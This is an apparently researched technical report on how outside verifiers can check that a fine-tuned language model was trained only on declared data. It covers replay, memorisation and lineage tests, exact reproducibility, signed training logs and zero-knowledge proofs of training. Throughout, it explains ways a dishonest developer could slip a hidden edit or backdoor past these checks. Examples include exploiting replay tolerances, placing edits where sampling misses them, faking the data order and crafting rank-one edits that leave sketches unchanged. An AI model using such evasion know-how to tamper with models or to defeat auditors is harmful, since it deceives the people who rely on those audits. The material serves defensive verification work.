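Changing one comma in one article changes the order of all 100,000 articles. The developer therefore has to finish the dataset before learning their order. It also can't train on one dataset and then declare another, because the order of the declared articles would not match the pattern of memorization in the checkpoints.

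The verifier can test the match by taking 100 articles from a segment and counting how many had a larger jump in memorisation than the median training article. If the declared order is wrong, the count should be about 50. A count of 70 or more would then occur by chance only about once in 25,000 tries, so a count that high would be strong evidence for the declared order.

This protects against someone who replaces the articles after the run, but not against someone who put false articles in the declared data from the start.

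### Adding undeclared data

In the experiment closest to a hidden edit, Choi and colleagues tested what happens when the trainer uses all the declared data and adds something else. They added either 50% more text from the web or 5% more text consisting of code from GitHub to one of GPT-2's 18 segments. They repeated this for an early, a middle and a late segment.

The memorisation test showed no difference, because the model had learned the declared texts as usual and the verifier could not test texts it did not know about. Replay did detect the additions, because when the verifier retrained the segment on only the declared data, the result was much further from the recorded checkpoint than two honest repeats were from each other. Replay also detected an addition of about 3% in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

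The verifier still has to know which segment to replay. The additions made the weights move unusually far, so the affected segments stood out. But a trainer could avoid this by removing as many declared texts as it adds.

Choi and colleagues developed a test for such removals. It sets a threshold for the jump in memorisation so that 10% of held-back texts fall below it. Suppose that only 1% of the texts in an honest segment fall below this threshold. If the trainer skipped half of the segment, the share should rise to about 5.5%. Dividing this by 10% gives 0.55, so the verifier can infer that the trainer skipped at most about 55% of the texts. In GPT-2, the test reliably distinguished complete segments from ones missing 5% of their data.

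A developer who wants to plant three false answers could swap far fewer articles. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, each segment of the news run contains 5,000 articles. Replacing 50 of them with false stories about the politician changes 1% of the segment. The verifier's 1% sample would contain 50 of the declared articles, and on average only 0.5 of those would be among the 50 that the developer replaced.

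Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address small additions of data, so it cannot detect an inserted backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger). It also cannot detect small changes to the weights. A trainer might also disguise a change by temporarily using a lower learning rate than it reports. A hidden edit requires these kinds of changes, so the protocol is much better at confirming the data claim than the nothing-else claim.

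Liu and Sharma (2026) similarly found in *Training Witnesses* that the memorisation test could not reliably detect added data. They compared it with their own method, which keeps a sealed log during training.

### Replaying every step

A verifier can replay all 20 segments of the news update rather than a sample, because the whole run takes a little over two hours on one chip. Even a model 100 times as large would need only about ten days of chip time. The remaining question is how small a change replay can detect.

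A verifier can easily catch an edit made after step 2,000 by checking that the last checkpoint is identical to the released weights. It should also check that each segment starts exactly where the previous one ended. Nguyen and colleagues point out that without these checks, a developer could submit segments from one run and a model from another. With them, the developer has to make the edit inside a segment, where the tolerance for rounding differences may hide it.

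Suppose the developer adds one step on 50 false articles to a segment of 100 steps. If all the steps are about the same length and point in the same direction, the extra step causes a replay error of about 1%. If their directions are unrelated, the steps partly cancel out, so the segment covers only about ten times the length of a single step and the error is about 10%. The true figure is probably in between.

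Whether the verifier would notice depends on the tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues tested replay on very small networks, with at most 500,000 parameters. They set the tolerance at ten times the largest error they saw when repeating their own honest run. For an image classifier, whose calculations the chips did not repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84%. In one segment, the trainer computed only 35 of the 50 steps. The segment still passed, because its error of 58% was below the tolerance of 65%. An extra step on false articles would have gone unnoticed. Tightening the tolerance would help, but the replay check already wrongly rejected 3% of honest runs of that network.

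The verifier can make the test more sensitive by calculating the error for each weight matrix separately. If a model has 225 matrices that all move about equally far, a change to one of them affects that matrix's error 15 times as much as the whole model's error. This would help against a hand edit like ROME's, which alters a single matrix, but not against extra articles, which change nearly every matrix. Bit-exact replay would be better still, because it needs no tolerance.

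Replay also requires the developer to hand over the articles, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier needs chips that can reproduce the run closely enough. Twenty checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model take up 280 gigabytes, not counting the optimiser's running averages, which the verifier also needs. For companies or countries that do not want to reveal this material, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests repeating parts of the run in a data centre that both sides trust.

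Choi and colleagues warn that their protocol does not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The training data does not exist before the run, so nobody can derive an order from it in advance. Many updates now include this kind of training, so such a record would cover only part of how they were made.

### Testing whether the update descends from the base model

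If the developer won't supply a record, the verifier can still use the weights to test whether the update is related to the base model. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that works whatever data the models were trained on.

Each MLP layer contains thousands of computing units. Rearranging them, together with their weights, does not affect the model's answers, so when training starts from random weights, any unit is equally likely to end up in any position. Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, nearly every unit matches the one in the same position. If the models are unrelated, the matches are random, so unit 1 might match unit 7,305. A rank correlation measures how closely the positions of matched units agree, and the test combines the results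 from all layers.

The researchers ran the test on 21 models with the same architecture as the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the test identified all 69. One of the models had trained on 750 billion more tokens than its base model, over 9,000 times as many as the news update. A variant of the test works even if somebody has deliberately shuffled the units, and it still identified related models after the researchers had retrained one of the MLP layers from scratch.

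This robustness makes the test good at catching a developer who names the wrong base model but useless for finding a hidden edit. The update would pass with or without the three false answers. It would also pass if the developer had secretly edited the base model and started the run from that copy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether one model is a fine-tune of the other or both come from a common ancestor.

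Newer work tries to determine which model descends from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) points out that most similarity measures give the same result whichever model came first, and proposes using a third model from the same family to determine the order. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) aims to recover whole family trees from the way fine-tuning makes some texts more likely. One intended use is checking that an updated model still belongs to the lineage its supplier reported. But even an accurate family tree doesn't show every change made to the weights between one model and the next.

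### Testing the order of the training data

A finished model also retains a faint trace of the order in which it saw its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this trace to show that one model derives from another. Models tend to memorize later texts better, so a derivative should assign slightly higher probability to texts from late in the original run than to early ones. If the trainer shuffled the data, an unrelated model should show no such trend, so one can calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a trend at least as strong by chance.

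The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but it becomes clear over enough texts. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, another family of open models, and obtained a p-value of at most 1 in 100 million for all but six. They needed only the probabilities each model gave to the texts. The three versions with the weakest results were also much worse than their base models at predicting text, so avoiding detection in this way would have meant a large loss of performance.

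The same method revealed an apparent error in the public documentation for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, which researchers had used widely to study how training works. According to the documentation, the model had trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but what it had memorized matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. This is a rare example of an outside test contradicting a developer's account of which dataset it used, although there is no sign that anybody meant to mislead.

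A verifier could apply the test to the news update without any checkpoints, using only the articles and their declared order. With 100,000 articles, a correlation of 0.01 would give a p-value of about 1 in 1,300, but one of 0.001 would be indistinguishable from chance. A clear result would support the claim about the training data, but it would not rule out 50 extra articles, because they would barely change the correlation.

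The developer could also fake the training order. Kuditipudi and colleagues designed the test for a trainer who wants to find out whether somebody else is using its model, and who therefore has no reason to falsify the order. But the developer of the news update could calculate the likelihood the finished model assigns to each article, sort the articles by it, and present that as the training order. Deriving the order from a hash of the dataset would prevent this.

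The developer may choose any 32-bit value for *r*, which leaves a small loophole. A developer who tried all 4.3 billion values would find some order that fits the model with a p-value of about 1 in 4 billion, even if the model had never seen the articles. The verifier should therefore require a p-value far below that, or have the developer publish *r* before the run.

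## Sealed records and exact replay

Proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data both have to allow small differences between a replay and the recorded weights, so a small edit can go undetected. Researchers have therefore tried to make training exactly repeatable, so that a verifier can reject a record if even one bit differs from the replay. This is practical for a fine-tune as small as the news update and would expose any altered step, but the developer has to prepare for it before training starts.

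### Why honest runs differ

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, give an example in the 16-bit format, whose largest number is 65,504:

$$(65504 - 65504) + 1 = 1, \qquad 65504 + (-65504 + 1) = 0$$

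Numbers of this size are 32 apart in the 16-bit format, so the computer rounds −65,503 to −65,504, and the 1 is lost.

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most language models, split each sum among many small units working in parallel. Different types of GPU split it differently, so their results can differ slightly, and these differences grow over a training run. When Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two short lists of numbers on two Nvidia GPUs, an A100 gave 0.0020, which is correct to the digits shown, and an L40S gave 0.

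Most training software has a deterministic setting that makes a program give the same result every time on one machine, but results can still differ between machines. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings on three types of Nvidia GPU and got different weights.

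### What a tolerance lets through

Suppose the verifier accepts replay errors of up to 5%, the lowest tolerance in the image-classifier tests by Nguyen and colleagues. If honest training moves the weights by 10 units in each of the 20 segments, the developer can shift them about 0.5 units away from the honest result in every segment. Each replay starts from the recorded checkpoint, which already includes the earlier shifts, so the verifier never measures their total. If all 20 shifts point the same way and later training does not undo them, they add up to 10 units, as far as honest training moves the weights in one segment.

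Tolerances may be harmless when the only differences come from rounding. But Badash and colleagues point out that nobody has shown tolerances are safe against someone who deliberately exploits them, as a developer with a hidden edit would.

### Making every bit match

The simplest solution is for the verifier to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the developer, both with deterministic settings. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, tested this on LoRA fine-tuning. They replayed 2,100 steps across three models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the record bit for bit. For the two smaller models, they also compared accuracy with ordinary training and found a difference of at most 0.011 percentage points.

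Deterministic settings slow training, especially on longer texts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the total slowdown was 13% with texts of 512 tokens, 26% with 1,024 and 50% with 2,048. Creating the records accounted for less than one percentage point of the slowdown.

Another approach is to fix the order of the arithmetic, so that different types of chip give the same result. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) does this with a library called RepOps. When multiplying two matrices, RepOps lets the GPU compute many entries of the result at once, but always adds up the terms for each entry in the same order.

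In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) extended the RepOps library to Apple GPUs and ordinary processors. To get identical results on every chip, they had to copy the behaviour of the least capable one. For example, Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so RepOps makes every other chip do the same.

Hawkeye, by contrast, leaves the developer's training unchanged. Badash and colleagues ran tests to work out how Nvidia's matrix units order and round their additions, then wrote a program that imitates them on an ordinary processor. The verifier only needs to know which GPU the developer used. The program reproduced every matrix multiplication they tried, including some using matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Training also involves other operations, so Hawkeye cannot yet replay a whole training step by itself.

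| Method | What the verifier can use | Effect on training time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | The same type of GPU and software | 13% to 50% longer | LoRA fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters |
| Arun and colleagues | Several types of Nvidia GPU | 126% longer | LoRA fine-tuning, 8 billion parameters |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs or ordinary processors | About 5 times as long | Training from scratch, 1.6 billion parameters |
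| Badash and colleagues | An ordinary processor | None | Matrix multiplication only |

An older method lets the developer keep its own type of GPU but requires a large log. Srivastava and colleagues had both the developer and the verifier calculate with extra digits and then round. When a result fell close to a rounding boundary, the developer logged which way it had rounded, and the verifier rounded the same way. This gave identical weights on three types of GPU for a model with 117 million parameters. Arun and colleagues put the log at 18 megabytes per step for a GPT-2 model, which would come to 36 gigabytes over 2,000 steps.

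### How ReplayAudit works

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit for a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model and wants to know whether the company did the work as agreed. In the running example, the company is the developer of the news update and the client is the verifier. The audit has five phases.

1. **Commit.** Before training, the developer publishes hashes, called commitments, of the base model, the settings and the articles.
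2. **Train.** At every step, the developer makes a record with hashes of the batch and of the model's full state before and after the step. The record also gives the model's prediction error, the learning rate and how far the weights moved. Each record contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old record would break every later link. The developer also saves a full checkpoint every few steps, including the optimiser's running averages and the state of the random-number generator.
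3. **Seal.** After the last step, the developer publishes a hash that covers all the records and another that covers the final weights. The verifier confirms that it has received them.
4. **Challenge.** A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the verifier will check. The developer cannot predict these numbers, so it cannot confine its cheating to steps that nobody will check.
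5. **Replay.** For each chosen step, the developer hands over the last checkpoint before it and the batches since then. The verifier repeats the steps and compares the results with the records. Any difference or missing file means rejection.

Xia and colleagues' implementation leaves out two parts of this design. It draws the random numbers locally and does not check that each batch belongs to the committed dataset. Without that check, if the developer trained the news update on 50 undeclared articles and recorded that batch accurately, the replay would still match perfectly. The verifier must therefore also confirm that every batch contains only declared articles, in the declared order.

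In their main test, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three violations: a false prediction error at step 19, a false report of the weight change at step 35, and a skipped weight update at step 51. The random challenge covered ten steps. The verifier accepted the first seven of these and rejected step 35, where the recorded weight change was zero but the replayed change was not. It stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training had taken 363 seconds.

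The verifier also caught the other two violations when Xia and colleagues directed it to those steps. None of the three violations involved extra data, but in a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the verifier rejected a run in which the researchers had swapped one batch for another. Replay can therefore detect an altered step if the verifier checks it, but the verifier has only some probability of checking any given step.

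### How many steps to check

If *k* of *N* steps are altered and the verifier picks *s* steps at random, the chance of picking at least one altered step is

$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose *s* steps that are all honest, divided by the number of ways to choose any *s* steps. The news update has 2,000 steps. If the verifier checks 100 of them, it has a 5% chance of picking the altered step when there is only one, and about a 64% chance of picking at least one when there are twenty. To have a 95% chance of picking the only altered step, it would have to check 1,900.

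Replay does somewhat better than this because the verifier also repeats the steps between the last checkpoint and the step it picked. With a checkpoint every five steps, the verifier would catch an edit in the first step after a checkpoint if it picked any of the five steps in that interval, which raises the chance of detection from 5% to about 23%. But a developer who knows the schedule can put the edit just before a checkpoint, where repeating the earlier steps helps much less.

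Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of picking an altered step by prioritizing unusual ones. Their method ranks steps by how much the reported prediction error changed and how far the weights moved, then makes about 80% of its checks among the top 15%. They tested it on 100-step runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how many checks each method needed for at least a 90% chance of picking an altered step, and how long the audit took.

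| Altered steps | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with four times the declared learning rate | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| 10 with four times the declared learning rate | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 with a skipped weight update | 37 | 46 | +38% |

Guided checks helped when the altered steps looked unusual but hurt otherwise. None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the method mostly checked the wrong steps. Xia and colleagues also calculated the number of checks using the positions of the altered steps, which a real verifier would not know.

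A hidden edit will probably resemble the skipped updates. A batch of 50 false articles in ordinary journalistic style should produce a typical prediction error and weight change. If it did not, the developer could report false figures, and the verifier would discover this only by replaying that step. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures for the altered steps in a 200-step run with more typical ones, guided sampling needed 92 checks and random sampling needed 74. A verifier looking for a hidden edit should therefore choose steps at random or replay them all.

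### Replaying the whole run

Checking a random sample of steps may take longer than replaying the whole run once. When Xia and colleagues checked all 100 steps of the 1.5-billion-parameter run, their program treated each step as a separate target and replayed 395 steps in total, because many of the segments overlapped. This took 766 seconds, or just under two seconds per replayed step. At that rate, a single pass through the run should take about 200 seconds, less than the 265 seconds they needed to check 37 random steps.

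Xia and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model took 3.47 seconds to process a batch of about 16,000 tokens. At that speed, an exact replay of the news update would take a little under five hours on one GPU of the same type. The verifier could start from the public base model, run all 2,000 steps and compare the final weights with the released ones, without needing any of the developer's intermediate checkpoints.

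If every bit matches, the released model is exactly what the declared code, settings and articles produce from the base model. This rules out an extra batch halfway through the run or a hand edit after step 2,000. A match is therefore much stronger evidence that the model reflects only its claimed training than any test of the finished model can provide.

A developer could still hide an edit in something it declared. For example, the training code might contain a line that changes one matrix at step 1,500, and a verifier who ran the code without reading it would reproduce the edit. Replay also misses false answers that come from the base model or the declared articles. Xia and colleagues simulated a trainer that openly committed to harmful data and then trained on it as promised. This was a negative control, a case their audit should not catch, and the audit detected it 0% of the time.

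The developer also has to use deterministic settings from the start and record its exact hardware and software. If it trained the news update in the usual way, the verifier may not be able to reproduce the weights exactly, even if the developer is honest and hands over everything. A mismatch is then not evidence of tampering, and the verifier has to check whether the weights match within a tolerance instead.

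Even with the right settings, a developer whose model fails the check might blame the verifier. Verde is designed to settle such disputes. The two sides compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the first training step where they disagree, then compare hashes of the individual operations within that step. A referee repeats only the first operation where they differ, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to run the model. The referee reaches the right answer as long as one side is honest. A newspaper or a court could therefore confirm that the developer's record is false without repeating the fine-tune.

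### Recording the run on the developer's machine

Full replay is less practical if the model is very large or the developer refuses to share its articles. Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, moves most of the work to the developer. During training, a recording program keeps a signed log and replays a random 1% of the steps. The verifier only has to check the log and the initial and final models.

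The program has to record the weights at every step, and hashing billions of numbers each time would be slow. It therefore makes a smaller sketch of each weight matrix *W* by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow matrix *Q*, and hashes the result:

$$S = WQ$$

If *Q* has 41 columns, each row of 4,096 weights shrinks to a sketch of 41 numbers. In exact arithmetic, someone who changes a row without changing its sketch must alter at least 42 of its weights in a coordinated way, so changes to fewer weights always show up.

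A ROME edit can change nearly every weight in a matrix *W*. It adds a rank-one matrix *ab*ᵀ to *W*, which changes the sketch by *a*(*b*ᵀ*Q*). A developer can read *Q* in the log and could look for a *b* that makes *b*ᵀ*Q* zero, which would leave the sketch unchanged. Liu and Sharma tested a related attack on a 100-million-parameter model, using ordinary optimisation to try to change its answers while preserving the sketch. The sketch detected every attempt, but they did not try a rank-one edit, so it is uncertain whether one could escape detection.

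The program selects a step for replay only after recording its result, so the developer cannot know in advance which steps are safe to alter. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, this method detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time, provided the amount was large enough to poison a model according to earlier research. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

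These detection rates depend on the altered data being spread over many steps. With 1% of steps replayed, the chance of replaying at least one of *k* altered steps is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 95% for 300 altered steps, 18% for twenty and only 1% for one. A developer who spread 50 false articles over 50 steps would face a 39% chance of detection, but putting them all in one batch would reduce it to 1%. The system is therefore good at detecting large amounts of undeclared data in a long run, but would probably miss a single altered step in a short one.

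The log also contains a hash of every short run of consecutive tokens in the training data, so a verifier can check whether a particular passage was there without relying on sampling or seeing the rest of the data. If the verifier suspects that the developer used a specific false article, it can search for passages from that article, but a paraphrase would not match.

The whole system also depends on the developer being unable to forge the recording program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it. Liu and Sharma assume this, but it is a strong assumption because the program runs on a computer that the developer controls. They obfuscated the program to make these attacks difficult. They then asked a coding agent based on the Kimi K3 model to produce a false log that would pass verification, and it failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit. A developer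 who wants to mislead voters could spend months on the problem.

Like a replay, the log also cannot reveal an edit that was already in the base model.

### A training run that anyone can audit

OPEN-1B avoids the problem of a tampered base model because its record goes back to random starting weights. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn trained this 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can choose a step, replay it on their own computer and compare the hash.

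This required the data order to stay the same on any number of chips. Training software usually divides the data among the available chips, so a run on 48 GPUs and a replay on one would process it in different orders. Donaghy and colleagues instead used the random seed to fix the sequence of text before dividing it. The auditor's computer then does the work of each of the 48 GPUs in turn and adds their results in the original order.

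Engineering problems stopped the run several times, and Donaghy and colleagues restarted it from earlier checkpoints, repeating some steps. This gave them an unplanned chance to test the method, by using the hashes of the repeated steps to check that each restart followed the original run.

A full audit would repeat all 80,957 steps of the run, which took 48 GPUs about 28 days. One GPU of the same type would need more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. By the same sampling formula, if volunteers have checked 60% of the steps at random, a single altered step has a 40% chance of being among the unchecked ones. The run has only one checkpoint per 100 steps, so a volunteer may have to replay up to 99 earlier steps to reach the one they want to check.

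Exact repeatability also made the model worse. Training was about five times slower than with standard software, even though Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic to speed it up. As a result, they could train OPEN-1B on only a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

With 16-bit arithmetic on one machine with eight GPUs, the reproducible version was about 12 times slower than standard software. That slowdown would be hard to accept for a large commercial model, but it matters much less for a small update. The news update would take one GPU about a day instead of two hours, but a verifier could replay it on a different type of chip.

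Auditors also have to trust the software that performs the replay. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary. If its code secretly altered the weights during training, it could alter them the same way during the replay, and every hash would still match.

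## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

To replay the news update exactly, the verifier needs all 100,000 articles. The developer may be unable to share them, for instance because it licensed them from newspapers. It could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it did a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the data. Alternatively, it could train on a chip that signs a record of the code and data it processed. Both methods can cover every step, whereas random checks could miss an altered one. But proofs still take a great deal of computation for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the verifier has to trust the manufacturer of an attested chip.

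### What the developer commits to and proves

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, describe a protocol for LoRA fine-tuning that fits the verifier's problem closely. Before training, the developer publishes three short fingerprints:

- a hash of the base model's weights
- a hash of the training program, including the optimiser, the learning rates, the LoRA settings and the rule for using the random seed
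- a commitment to the dataset

The dataset commitment is a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each article, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. With 100,000 articles, that takes 17 rounds. To show later that an article belongs to the dataset, the developer needs only 17 other hashes.

For each training step, the developer proves that it took the batch from the committed dataset, calculated the gradients as declared, and applied the optimiser correctly to the add-on's weights. Each proof includes hashes of the model before and after the step, so the proofs form a chain from the base model to the update. The developer combines all 2,000 proofs into one, which the verifier checks against the three fingerprints and the hash of the released weights.

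If the check succeeds and the proof system is sound, the released weights cannot contain an undeclared batch or a later hand edit, because either would change the final hash. This holds whatever else the developer ran on its computers. The proof therefore supports both the claim that the model was trained on the declared data and the claim that nothing else changed the weights.

As with replay, the verifier has to read the training program, and a valid proof does not rule out falsehoods in the base model or the declared articles. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which companies often treat as a trade secret. Being able to see the procedure helps a verifier look for hidden edits.

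Most existing proofs of training show that the final model follows from the training data and a random seed, according to *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025). A developer who can choose the seed could train the model many times with different seeds and release the version whose errors suit them best. The seed should therefore come from a public source after the developer has committed to the data.

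Akgül and colleagues let the developer either publish the seed, so that anyone can work out the batches, or keep the order secret and prove only that each article belongs to the dataset. Secrecy adds about 6% to the proving time. It also makes it harder to tell whether the developer used some articles more often than others, so the verifier should ask for a public seed.

### How checking can take less work than training

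Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer says that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Calculating the product directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If any entry of *C* is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the developer did not know *r* when it chose *C*.

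Zero-knowledge systems use a related method called sumcheck, which works even if the verifier never sees the matrices. Xia, Xu and Wang explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that sumcheck reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds. A sum of 4,096 terms, for example, takes 12 rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a small polynomial that has to fit its earlier replies. The verifier doesn't have to be present, because the developer can derive the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far.

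Some operations, such as the exponentials that turn logits into probabilities, are not sums or products. For these, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct values.

These proofs require exact whole numbers, whereas GPUs round their results. Existing systems therefore multiply every number by a fixed scale and round the result. With a scale of 16,384, for example, 0.37 becomes 6,062. The proof covers this whole-number version of the training, so the developer has to release the weights that version produces. In Akgül and colleagues' tests, the resulting models predicted text slightly worse, with perplexity 2% to 3% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

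Their proof also allows a small error in each calculation, which brings back the problem of tolerances. As they describe it, each updated weight can be off by slightly more than 0.003 by default. LoRA fine-tuning often uses a learning rate of around 0.0002, at which their optimiser, AdamW, moves each weight by roughly 0.0002 per step. If the software follows the description, a developer could shift every trained weight by more than ten times the normal amount at each step and still pass. Akgül and colleagues say that attempts to exploit the tolerance fail because the proof enforces it at every step, but permitted errors can still add up over 2,000 steps.

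### What a proof would cost for the news update

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements in *VeriLoRA*, first published in 2025 as *zkLoRA*. They tested six models with 3 billion to 13 billion parameters on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving one training step on a single text took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for the largest. Committing to the model's weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, but the developer should have to do this only once because the base weights stay frozen. Checking a proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds.

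Liao and colleagues describe proving as about a thousand times slower than ordinary training, but their figures suggest a smaller gap. For the 3-billion-parameter model, an ordinary training step took 0.89 seconds, and proving it took about 137 times as long.

VeriLoRA also proves less than the verifier needs. Its protocol commits to the base weights and the add-on's starting values, but does not show that each batch came from a dataset fixed in advance. A developer could therefore train correctly on 50 false articles and still get a valid proof. The measurements cover single steps rather than a complete run, and the add-on changes only one type of matrix in each layer.

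Akgül and colleagues' protocol does tie each batch to the dataset. Their reported times are also much shorter. With batches of 64 texts of up to 2,048 tokens, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16, on a server with two to four GPUs. Checking the final proof took 0.18 seconds. When they altered the learning rate or an optimiser setting, the proof failed.

However, they don't say which model they used or how large it was, and Xia and colleagues' review lists its size as not reported. At 16.8 seconds for 64 texts, the system would handle each text more than 400 times as fast as VeriLoRA does with a 3-billion-parameter model. The model may have been very small, or the reported times may not cover the whole batch. Either way, the times are a poor guide to how long a 7-billion-parameter model would take.

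The table shows what the reported times imply for 2,000 steps.

| Basis of the estimate | Texts per step | Time to prove 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, model size unknown | 64 | 9 to 17 hours on a server with 2 to 4 GPUs |
| VeriLoRA, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 1 | 2.8 to 5.8 days on one GPU |
| VeriLoRA, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 50 | 141 to 289 days on one GPU |

The last row best matches the running example of a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 50 articles per step. Its figure is based on the assumptions that proving time grows in proportion to the number of articles and that the articles are about as long as the texts Liao and colleagues used. The true figure may be lower, because part of the work does not grow with the amount of text. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of LoRA fine-tuning, the work of using the commitments to the frozen weights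 stayed nearly constant between 64 and 2,048 tokens.

The proof would take 3,400 to 6,900 GPU-hours in total. The developer can prove many steps in parallel after training, so 100 GPUs would need about one and a half to three days. At $2 per GPU-hour, the proof would cost between $7,000 and $14,000, compared with a few dollars for the training itself. A company that wanted to answer a public accusation could afford this, but few would pay it for every minor update.

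A proof might not save the verifier time either. Checking a VeriLoRA proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.2 seconds. If each of the 100,000 articles needed its own proof, checking them all would take about 62 hours, whereas an exact replay takes less than five. The developer could avoid this by combining the proofs, as Akgül and colleagues did with 10,000 steps in under nine minutes. But for an update this small, the main benefit of a proof is that the articles stay private.

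### Proofs that leave out the training

Some proofs that need less computation have similar names but establish something else. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls its method a proof of training, but the method certifies how the finished model performs. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses some texts, so it cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts, such as how well it predicts each next token.

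The proving time does not depend on how long the training took. With 512 tokens of text, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

This could help a verifier test a model whose weights are secret. For example, the verifier could confirm the probability that the committed model assigns to a sentence saying that a court convicted the politician. But the verifier has to think of the sentence first, and the proof does not show where the answer came from. In the running example, the weights are public, so the verifier can run the model directly.

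ZKPROV, a method from 2025, links a model to a dataset that an authority has approved and signed. A hospital could use it to show that its model comes from approved patient records without revealing them. ZKPROV reduces computation by not proving every training step, so it supports the claim about the dataset but can't rule out an extra batch or a later hand edit.

*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (Shang and Chen, 2026) proposes proofs that an update differs from its base model only within set limits, such as the size or rank of the change. These limits would expose a developer who secretly replaced much of the model. But a ROME edit has rank one, so it could fit within them. A developer who declared LoRA training at rank 16 could train at rank 15 and use the remaining rank for an edit to the same matrix. The combined update would also pass the rank check that a verifier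 can run on public weights. A proof of every training step would catch the edit, because the declared training would not produce the released weights.

### The case that proofs can scale

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that proofs could work even for the largest training runs. They cite an earlier estimate that proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Their own design would add roughly 2% to 10%, and they expect a working version to take about three years to build.

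The trainer would publish hashes of the data, the starting weights and a specification of the training procedure. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results at every step, while a separate device recorded the traffic between the trainer's computers. An auditor would then choose some steps and some of the numbers calculated in them. The trainer would repeat those steps on its GPUs and prove that the chosen numbers were correct. The proof would reproduce the GPUs' rounding, so the trainer would not need to convert the model to whole numbers.

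Much of the saving comes from proving only a small sample of the work. By checking 4,605 random entries in the result of a matrix multiplication, the auditor would almost certainly detect a change that affected at least 1% of the result's entries. But if a hidden edit changed only one of the result's 4,096 columns, the sample would miss it about 32% of the time. The auditor would also have to choose the altered step to check, which is the same weakness as in sampled replay.

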